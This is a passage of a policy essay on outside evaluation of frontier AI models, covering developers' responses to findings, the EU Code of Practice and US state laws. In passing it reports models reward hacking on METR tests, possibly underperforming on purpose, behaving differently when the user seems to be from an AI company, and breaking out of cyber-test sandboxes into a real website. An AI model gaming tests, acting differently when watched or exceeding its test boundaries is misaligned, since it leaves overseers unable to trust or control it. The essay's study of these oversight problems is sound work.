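OpenAI has been vaguer about biology. It writes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its work with CAISI and UK AISI, including on safeguards against biological misuse, "led to concrete improvements in our systems". It doesn't name the improvements, so readers can't tell whether the institutes found a serious gap or suggested a small adjustment. Even without describing the fixes, OpenAI could say how serious the problems were and whether anyone had tested the fixes.

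### How often findings get a public response

These cases may not be typical, since people are more likely to document a consultation that went well. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a broader set of cases. For this paper, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had released between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public signs that anyone had acted on the findings.

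| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with a qualifying company response | 25 |
| Of those 179, findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |

Each of the 211 findings had to be empirical and point to a possible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Using those frameworks was sensible, because a company can't easily object to being measured by its own standards. These requirements excluded more than four-fifths of the findings, so it would be wrong to say that companies ignored 86% of everything outsiders told them.

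The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance. They counted a company's response only if it was a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding.

Governments did not do much more than developers. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action that could force a developer to act.

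The 86% figure measures how often the public can see a response, which is different from how often a company acted. A developer may have fixed the problem without announcing the fix, or announced it without crediting anyone. Its own team may have found the same flaw first. Some problems disappear when a company replaces the model. A company that describes its work without naming a specific mitigation, as OpenAI did on biological safeguards, would presumably get no credit for that work.

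The strict definition also excludes some useful effects. Anthropic's corrections to its reports after METR's reviews improved an argument but were not mitigations. OpenAI's changes after the gpt-oss review were mostly to its tests. For Opus 4, Anthropic described a specific repair to the model, but it was responding to its own observations as well as Apollo's, so a coder could reasonably question whether to credit Apollo. A researcher looking only for credited mitigations might find little in three of the best-documented consultations so far.

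The sample could also make companies look better than they are. The study covers only published reports, and developers have sometimes had the right to approve what evaluators publish, so some of the most damaging findings may never have become public. But the study would also miss any flaw that a company quickly fixed after an evaluator reported it privately, which would make companies look worse than they are. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

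Casper was not neutral on the subject. He co-wrote the case for auditing with Brundage and colleagues, as well as the September paper on embedded assessments. He also worked on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which argues that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous. Someone with these views might judge a borderline response more harshly, especially on whether it was "proportionate". But even if a more lenient coder had doubled the number of qualifying responses to 50, about 72% of the significant findings would still lack one.

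The Belfer Center study is therefore good evidence that companies rarely document their responses in a way outsiders can verify, but much weaker evidence that they neglect the findings. The lack of documentation is still a serious problem, because without it the public has to take a company's word on whether it acted on a finding.

### When the finding itself may be wrong

Developers can reply that some outside results are invalid, and that a bad test is no reason to redesign a safeguard. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is written for evaluators, but it also sets out the grounds on which a developer might reject a result. OpenAI wants each report to state what claim the test was meant to support. The claim could be about the most a model can do, how well a safeguard holds up, or how several models compare. A test can be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. For example, giving every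 model the same simple tools may make a comparison fair but still understate what each model could do with better ones.

The playbook then lists five things that can distort a result. A model can look more capable than it is if it cheats by exploiting a shortcut in the task (reward hacking) or has seen the answers before. It usually looks less capable than it is if it refuses to answer, deliberately does badly, or is given a broken task that can't be solved.

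OpenAI's main example of cheating is METR's test of GPT-5.4, where correcting for cheating cut the estimated length of task the model could complete from about 13 hours to about 6. The first figure greatly overstated the model's ability, but METR's own reviewers found the problem. The example shows that a careful evaluator can correct its own results, and it does not support letting developers decide which results count.

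A newer case was harder to resolve. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reported that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated 11.3 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable. The lower figure is a better guide to what the model can do without cheating. But the cheating is also a finding, since a model that looks for ways around its instructions may be dangerous for that reason. A developer that dismissed the whole test as invalid would lose this information.

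Most of OpenAI's five problems can also affect a developer's own tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on the company's alignment tests. A developer that set aside an outside warning just because the methods were uncertain would, by the same reasoning, have to set aside much of its internal evidence that a model is safe.

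Developers also control many of the conditions that make outside tests weak. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Suppose a company gives an evaluator a week with a model and then objects that the evaluator's set-up was poor. The objection may be correct, but the company could have prevented the problem by allowing another week.

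### Justified rejection or neglect

A developer can take advice seriously and still reject it. The rejection is easiest to trust when the developer gives a specific reason that others could check. For example, OpenAI refused to drop ProtocolQA, arguing that the test measured something its other tests did not. A biologist could confirm or dispute that, and keeping the test preserved an extra safety check. OpenAI gave a weaker reason for not using a stronger set-up in all its tests. It expected "limited" further gains, but it hadn't run all the tests that would have shown this.

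OpenAI's handling of the thresholds looks more like neglect, at least from outside. METR asked twice for clear criteria, and OpenAI's second answer was that criteria existed but METR couldn't see them. OpenAI may have had a good reason, such as a concern that publishing the thresholds would help someone train a model to stay just below them. But OpenAI could have given its reason, or shown METR the thresholds under the existing confidentiality agreement.

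The developer's next step is also informative. If it thinks a test was unfair, it can run a fairer version or ask the evaluator to. Anthropic had a plausible explanation for the alarming results of Apollo's tests, and it could have tested that explanation by giving Apollo the final model. A developer should be equally strict about results it likes. One that checks every alarming finding for cheating and contamination, but accepts reassuring ones without checking for refusals or deliberate failure, is probably looking for excuses.

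Silence is the hardest response to interpret, and it may have been the response to many of the 154 findings. Developers could make their responses much clearer by publishing a short list of serious outside findings that marks each one as fixed, disputed or still open, and leaves out the dangerous details. Unresolved problems would then stay visible from one model to the next. This would move a lot of advice from the first level to the second without giving anyone a veto.

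Evaluators can check for fixes without such a list. If a government institute reports a jailbreak and hears nothing, it can try the same attack on the company's next model. If the attack fails, the company may well have fixed the problem quietly. If it still works months later, and the company has neither offered a fix nor explained why it accepts the risk, the institute can fairly call that neglect.

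## What the law requires of developers

A company that leaves a known jailbreak unfixed may be negligent, but it has not necessarily broken any law. That depends on which kind of duty the law imposes. Three kinds matter for outside experts:

- A duty to describe how the company uses them. A company that uses none can comply by admitting it.
- A duty to use them, for instance by having an independent evaluator test each new model.
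- A duty to act on what they find, for instance by repairing a safeguard before release.

Most current rules impose the first kind. The second is rare and the third barely exists, although a regulator may be able to intervene when a developer dismisses a serious warning.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

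Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. The article doesn't mention outside evaluators. A recital, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act, mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The companies' own frameworks contain much the same qualifier.

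The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, though following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). A company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

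The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so a developer that avoids choosing an evaluator could still have its model evaluated by experts the Commission chooses.

### Who has to know what

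The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires less outside expertise at the start of an assessment than at the testing stage. Signatories must gather background information on each risk, and the chapter lists eight kinds of method, including web searches, literature reviews, forecasts, and expert interviews or panels. A company can choose methods other than interviews or panels, so it could build a threat model for biological weapons without speaking to an outside virologist.

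When a developer identifies risks, it must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and from the EU's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts. The panel can raise a risk without being asked.

Signatories must also always assess four risks, the same four as in OpenAI's governance framework. This gives them less discretion over which risks to assess. Anthropic's policy, for example, has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, but as a signatory the company must assess that risk and, unless an exemption applies, have outsiders test for it.

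Appendix 3.4 of the chapter covers the people who run the tests. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. The appendix gives three signs that someone is qualified:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published test for that risk which is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

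These are only indications, but a team of engineers, product managers and lawyers would probably not qualify to test for biological weapons.

The teams also need enough time, computing power and access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, and outside evaluators are also entitled to adequate time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, no outside tester had continuous access for more than two to three weeks, or 10 to 15 business days. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because the 20 days is an example and includes design and analysis that evaluators can partly do without the model. But a developer that gives outside evaluators a week should be able to justify it.

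### Outside evaluation and its two exemptions

Appendix 3.5 contains the Code's main duty to use outsiders. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. There are only two exemptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
2. The company fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is the chapter's example of such a search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

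The company must meet three conditions to use the first exemption. It must not reasonably foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the company must have no good reason, such as a known difference between the models, to expect materially more risk. This should exempt many smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, but seldom a new flagship. The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a model that is better only at hacking would still need outside cyber tests.

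The reference model is a weaker point. It can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out, or one that has since gone through the full assessment process and whose report the AI Office has received. In either case, the company must know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. But no outsider needs to have tested it. If a company finds no evaluator for one model and judges its risks acceptable, it can use that model as the reference for the next. Both models could then reach the market without outside tests and still comply with the Code.

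The second exemption accounts for the shortage of qualified evaluators. The drafters sensibly require an early search, which stops a company from approaching evaluators a few days before launch and claiming none were free. They don't specify what the company has to pay, so it might offer too little to attract anyone, although the duty to give evaluators adequate time and resources would count against it.

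Evaluators who need confidential information must also agree to protect it, so a company can reject one who won't. But the company can't demand control over the evaluator's conclusions. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. By this definition, Scale AI could hardly count as independent of Meta, its part-owner. It is less clear how the definition applies to an evaluator that gets a quarter of its income from one developer.

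### What follows the tests

After release, a company must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, to that version's written reasoning if available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Only the "similarly safe" exemption applies, so a company that found no evaluators before launch has to offer access afterwards.

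These evaluators get protections that many have lacked. A company may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or publications if they follow certain rules, such as not putting the public at significant risk. It normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. These terms are much better for evaluators than a contract that requires the company's written approval to publish. The protections don't explicitly cover evaluators who test a model before release, but under the chapter, those evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings.

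The duty to act on findings is much weaker. A signatory must take its evaluations into account and may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but it makes that determination itself. An evaluator who thinks the risks are unacceptable can't stop the release. The company must, however, send the AI Office a Model Report that states whether and how the evaluators' input informed its decision. On the scale of weight used earlier, the company should at least answer their findings in writing.

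The public may never see this answer. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary needn't mention evaluators. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge compliance. For example, xAI's system card for Grok 4.1 gives no details of outside testing, but testing may have taken place or an exemption may have applied, and any justification would have gone to the AI Office.

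### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states take roughly the opposite approach. They require a developer to tell the public how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but they don't require it to let outsiders test the model.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their duties on outside assessment apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

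| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Framework must describe the use of third parties | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Report on each new model must state how far third-party evaluators were involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
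| Outsiders must test the model | No | No | No |
| Outsiders must audit the developer | No | No | Every year, for compliance |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

As of December 2026, only California's law has taken effect. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments and states how much outside evaluators were involved, but it may lawfully use none.

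The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same list. The main difference here is that it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, including further reporting requirements. The office might require developers to state how long each evaluator had access to the model. It would probably find it harder to require outside tests, since its power mainly concerns reporting and publication.

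All three states also require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which turns the companies' promises into legal duties. How much this requires of a developer depends on the framework's wording. A developer that promised to have two outside virologists review every dangerous model could face a penalty for using only one virologist, but a promise to consult experts "where appropriate" gives a state very little to enforce. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer the vaguer wording. Developers must publish a justification for any material change to a framework within 30 days, so weakening a firm promise would cause some embarrassment.

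California and New York could have required more of developers. An early version of California's SB 53 required annual third-party audits. *SB 53*, an analysis of that version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the audits would start only in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reports that by September 2025 legislators had dropped the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The final bill, in the committee's words, "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

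New York's legislature passed an audit requirement too, but the state removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A separate bill in the New York State Senate would have third parties verify whether developers follow their frameworks.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois kept the audit requirement and set it to start two years earlier than California had planned. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. It requires developers to have outsiders check their conduct rather than their models.

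The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough authority. That assessment could be valuable at a company whose risk director reports to the executive in charge of launches.

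The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring a few specialists, which should make auditors easier to find than evaluators. However, such a firm's audits might check paperwork thoroughly but lack depth on scientific subjects such as virology. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, but it must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit.

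The developer may redact the published copy of the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also appear to be entitled only to a redacted version, whereas the EU's AI Office can see much more.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty, but the law lists none for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. This gap is smaller than it seems because the recommendations concern compliance, so a company that ignores one may still be breaking the law at the next audit a year later. The gap would matter more if an auditor recommended something the law doesn't require, such as more outside testing, because the company could publish that advice without following it.

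The maximum penalty for a first violation is small, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a thorough audit could cost as much as that or more, so a company might save little or nothing by complying in the first year. Bad publicity and the higher penalty for later violations are probably better reasons to comply.

### Federal action and testing agreements

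The state laws may not last in their current form. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't overturn a state law by itself, since that would take a successful court challenge or an act of Congress. New York still finalised its law in March, and Illinois passed a stricter one in July.

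Congress might instead adopt something like the Illinois model. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from two federal legislators, called the "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits. Licensing would address one weakness of the Illinois law, which lets a company choose the most lenient firm that meets a vague standard of competence. The draft is still far from becoming law. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

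A developer can comply with Illinois's act by following a federal law that the state has approved, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as, or substantially equivalent to, the state's. Congress could still override the state's act completely. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that, until Congress does, the three states have in effect created a national framework. This seems right, since a developer is unlikely to prepare a separate framework for each state.

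Federal testing depends on agreements with the companies. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. None of the three state laws requires a developer to make or maintain such an agreement. If CAISI tests a model, the developer's published report must describe CAISI's involvement, but the developer doesn't have to publish CAISI's findings.

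The agreements could still matter legally in Europe. An institute such as CAISI or UK AISI doesn't depend on developers for money, so it could presumably serve as an independent evaluator under the Code. A company that already works with one would find it harder to claim that no qualified evaluator was available, at least for the risks the institute tests.

### A release without outside testing

Suppose a large developer releases its most capable model yet without any outside testing, and says that no qualified evaluator was available.

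A developer that has signed the EU Code can't use the "similarly safe" exemption for a model that is more capable than its predecessors. To release such a model without outside evaluation, it has to show that it searched for evaluators early and promptly notified those it found. If it ran a public call for 20 business days and nobody suitable applied, it has probably met the Code's conditions. It must still allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model, justify the missing tests in its Model Report and open the model to outside evaluators after release. The AI Office may not see the justification before the launch, because a company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

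If the developer sent its first emails a week before the launch, the exemption doesn't apply. The Code is voluntary, so breaking it isn't an offence in itself, but the developer would lose its simplest way to show that it complied with the Act. The Commission could investigate, appoint its own experts and impose a fine if it found that the developer had broken the Act. A developer that never signed the Code could argue that its internal tests were enough. The Commission might disagree, but it would have to rely on the Act's general wording.

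In California, a developer may release a model without outside testing unless its own framework promised that testing. The developer must disclose that no third-party evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to say why. Giving a reason is riskier than giving none, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If an evaluator could show that the company had turned down its offer to test the model, the stated reason might lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

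New York will treat the case in much the same way from January 2027, with a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Illinois will do the same during 2027. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could also look for evidence of the search if the developer had promised one in its framework, and would have to report a material failure to carry it out. The auditor wouldn't test the model, so the audit wouldn't supply the missing evaluation.

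The excuse would be much weaker for the audit, because Illinois law makes no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor.

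## Whether developers should choose when to consult outsiders

A developer can release a dangerous model in California without consulting anyone outside the company, as long as it discloses that it did so. Whether the law should allow this depends partly on what outside experts are for. They can improve an assessment with knowledge the developer lacks, and they can tell the public, a board or a regulator things the developer would not have volunteered. A developer that chooses when to consult them therefore has some control over how well others can judge its decisions.

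### Who can question the developer

In a widely used 2007 definition, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a system card has explained itself. But if nobody can make it answer a follow-up question, or penalise it for a bad answer, it isn't accountable in Bovens's sense.

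Most external experts aren't a forum either. A virologist on a two-day contract can ask questions but has little power to act on the answers. Experts help mainly by giving a forum information it would struggle to get by itself, such as that a safeguard fails in a particular way.

If a developer consults no one, others could still question it. Its board could demand an explanation and dismiss the chief executive, although most of what directors know comes from people who work for that executive. In Europe, the AI Office can ask for evidence and the Commission can impose fines. An American state can penalise a false statement about an assessment but has little basis for questioning the assessment's quality. Journalists and customers can ask anything, but the company does not have to answer.

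Courts can impose serious consequences, but usually after someone has been hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 1988, when a graduate student released a self-copying program that compromised 5 to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Policymakers had no rules for such cases, so the main response was to prosecute the student, and the security weaknesses remained.

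### The case for discretion

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" in its report on third-party assessments. The report doesn't argue against compulsory consultation, but its reasons together make a fairly good case, with five premises, for letting developers decide.

#### Internal teams know the system best

To judge whether an outsider would add anything, someone has to know what has changed since the last model, and often only the developer's staff do. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that even when the risks are greatest, third parties should probably produce only a small share of the facts in a risk analysis, with the company reporting the rest.

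However, a developer can know its model well without knowing what people could do with it. The Forum itself thinks outsiders may be especially useful in highly specialised or classified fields, where developers may lack the data or expertise.

Models may also behave slightly differently with insiders than with everyone else. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they could make the results of a developer's own tests slightly too reassuring.

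The best argument for letting developers choose is that outsiders can't interpret such results without help from the staff. That is a good reason to involve staff in every assessment, but it doesn't justify letting them decide whether outsiders are needed.

#### The science of evaluation is young

The Forum notes that no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. A compulsory test might therefore produce a result that nobody knows how to interpret.

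The same uncertainty affects the developer's own tests, though. When methods are unreliable, it helps to have several people try different ones, and the Forum says agreement between independent parties using different methods strengthens confidence in a result. Legislators can require an outside assessment and leave the method to the assessors, which would address the objection that a law might make everyone use a bad method for years.

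#### There are too few qualified evaluators

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Few organisations could provide such a team. If every developer suddenly had to hire an evaluator, some would have to settle for a weak one, and good evaluators would have less time for each model.

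The shortage of specialists is probably the strongest practical argument for discretion, at least for the next few years. But discretion partly causes the shortage, since an organisation is unlikely to hire and train twenty specialists if its clients can cancel whenever they like. Legislators could announce a requirement early and phase it in, starting with the most dangerous models.

The shortage is also worse for some kinds of expert than for others. The Forum says that people who combine deep knowledge of AI with knowledge of biology or cybersecurity are rare. Virologists who could spend two days criticising a threat model are easier to find.

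#### Sharing access creates security risks

Recent evidence supports this premise. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside cyber evaluations had gone wrong. UK AISI had deliberately given models internet access without explaining how they could use it. At Irregular, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. Models acted outside the test's boundaries in both cases, and at Irregular one broke into a real website that it apparently treated as part of the exercise. UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but the evaluation had started three days earlier.

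Each additional organisation that tests models' hacking ability adds another chance of a mistake. But the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own evaluation, and Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. These incidents are better evidence that testing hacking ability is dangerous than that outsiders are unusually careless. OpenAI responded by reviewing its rules on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test, and said it wanted to preserve rigorous outside evaluation.

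The risk also depends on what access the outsider gets. A biologist reviewing a threat model doesn't need access to the AI model. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British security think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts to match types of access with their risks and ways to reduce them. The most informative tests often need the riskiest access, and a developer could object for that reason. In those cases, it could require evaluators to work on its premises, under its security rules.

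#### Fixed rules go stale

If a law had specified a particular virology test two years ago, it would now require a test on which every recent model far outscores the experts. The Forum wants testing practice to advance alongside longer-term standards, so that companies can adapt.

This is a good argument against writing tests into law, but a rule requiring someone qualified and independent to examine the most dangerous models would go out of date more slowly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that building codes change constantly as engineering advances, and people still build houses.

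Governments can be slow, however. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so a regulator would need the power to update the details of its rules without waiting for a new law.

Most of these premises are about how to consult outsiders. They support giving developers considerable freedom over methods, timing and depth of access, especially for low-risk models, but give much less support to letting a developer release its most dangerous model without any outside assessment.

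### The case against discretion

#### The developer profits from a favourable result

Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said in a talk that under current practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

Bommasani and colleagues describe companies in two industries that publicly cast doubt on what their own research had found. Tobacco companies' research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements stressing the uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Independent assessment could have given governments better evidence much earlier.

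The comparison with tobacco companies is a little unfair to AI companies, and Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean that the motives are the same. Anthropic published Apollo's advice not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI announced that its own model had reached the Critical level. Tobacco companies did nothing comparable. But like tobacco companies, AI companies hold most of the evidence about their products and make money if others find it reassuring.

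Competition might lead companies to adopt responsible practices without new rules. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which supports his view, though it later agreed to narrower terms. But Amodei also warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. A company under pressure to launch could decide that outside assessment is inappropriate just when it would be most useful.

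#### The developer chooses its critics

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly across companies, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. The study could only include relationships that companies and evaluators had disclosed.

A developer can get a favourable answer without hiring a bad expert. If Anthropic had consulted only the one chemist of the three who gave Mythos 5.1 a zero, it could have truthfully reported that an outside expert found the model useless.

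Developers can fairly reply that they sometimes choose harsh critics, as Anthropic did with Apollo, and that a regulator would be biased too. But outsiders can't tell how often developers choose harsh critics, because companies seldom name the people they considered and rejected.

Critics whom the developer didn't invite may have trouble testing its model. Bommasani and colleagues report that many developers' terms of service prohibit some safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw could lose access. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for such work.

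#### Consultation can reassure people without changing anything

A company can say it worked with dozens of experts whether it followed all of their advice or none. Readers may also assume that the experts approved of the result. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers could mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so the warning is partly a criticism of cheaper competitors, but the problem is real.

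*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* goes further, arguing that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. An evaluator has to show that a model is dangerous, probably with less time and information than the company has, instead of the company having to show that it is safe. On this view, voluntary evaluation could be worse than none, because a failure to find danger would count in the company's favour.

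That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since METR and UK AISI have found weaknesses that developers could then fix. Even advice that a company ignores can be useful if it becomes public, as happened with the well-being council's objections to adult mode, though the public learned about those from the press.

#### The developer decides whose harms count

The choice of experts depends on an earlier choice of which harms to assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly designed third-party assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

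If a model used in recruitment unfairly rejected thousands of disabled applicants, the rejections would cause no deaths and probably less than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so OpenAI's definition of severe risk wouldn't cover them. The company would have no reason under its governance framework to consult a disability specialist or an employment lawyer. Bommasani and colleagues think outsiders from varied backgrounds are vital for finding risks that developers overlook, because developers' staff often differ from the people AI harms most.

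A safety framework can't cover every harm, and it can reasonably concentrate on catastrophes. But some other process then has to deal with the remaining harms, since requiring a developer to consult more virologists would not help the rejected applicants. People outside the company should have a say in which harms the framework covers.

### Compulsory audits and box-ticking

If the law required consultation, developers might do the minimum. They could hire the least demanding firm, give it a narrow question and file the report. This could leave the public worse off if people trusted the audit more than they had trusted the company.

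New York City's experience with hiring software shows how this can happen. A 2021 law required employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, they found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers had a lot of discretion over whether their tools were covered.

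The law made audits compulsory but let employers judge whether they needed one. This is a better argument for a clear rule on when developers must consult outsiders than for making consultation voluntary.

A clear trigger wouldn't guarantee a good audit, though. Desai points out that the White House accord of 29 September calls for independent assessments but doesn't specify who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

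An audit also does little if nobody acts on it. Miranda Bogen, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta and co-wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's article, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Audits would be harder to treat as a formality if each one began by checking whether the company had fixed the serious problems found in the last one.

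### Drugs, nuclear plants and banks

Other industries have used outside experts and inspectors for decades. US arrangements for three of them compare with voluntary AI assessment roughly as follows.

| | Who chooses the outsiders? | Who pays? | Is their view binding? | Must anyone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug advisory committees | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA, partly from industry fees | No | The FDA must document the reasons for its decision |
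| Resident nuclear inspectors | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Commission, mostly from industry fees | Not by itself, but the Commission can order a shutdown | The plant must normally answer a notice of violation |
| Bank examiners | The bank's regulator | The regulator, often from fees on banks | Not by itself, but the regulator can issue binding orders | The bank's management must respond |
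| Voluntary AI assessment | The developer | The developer, donors or a government | No | Usually not |

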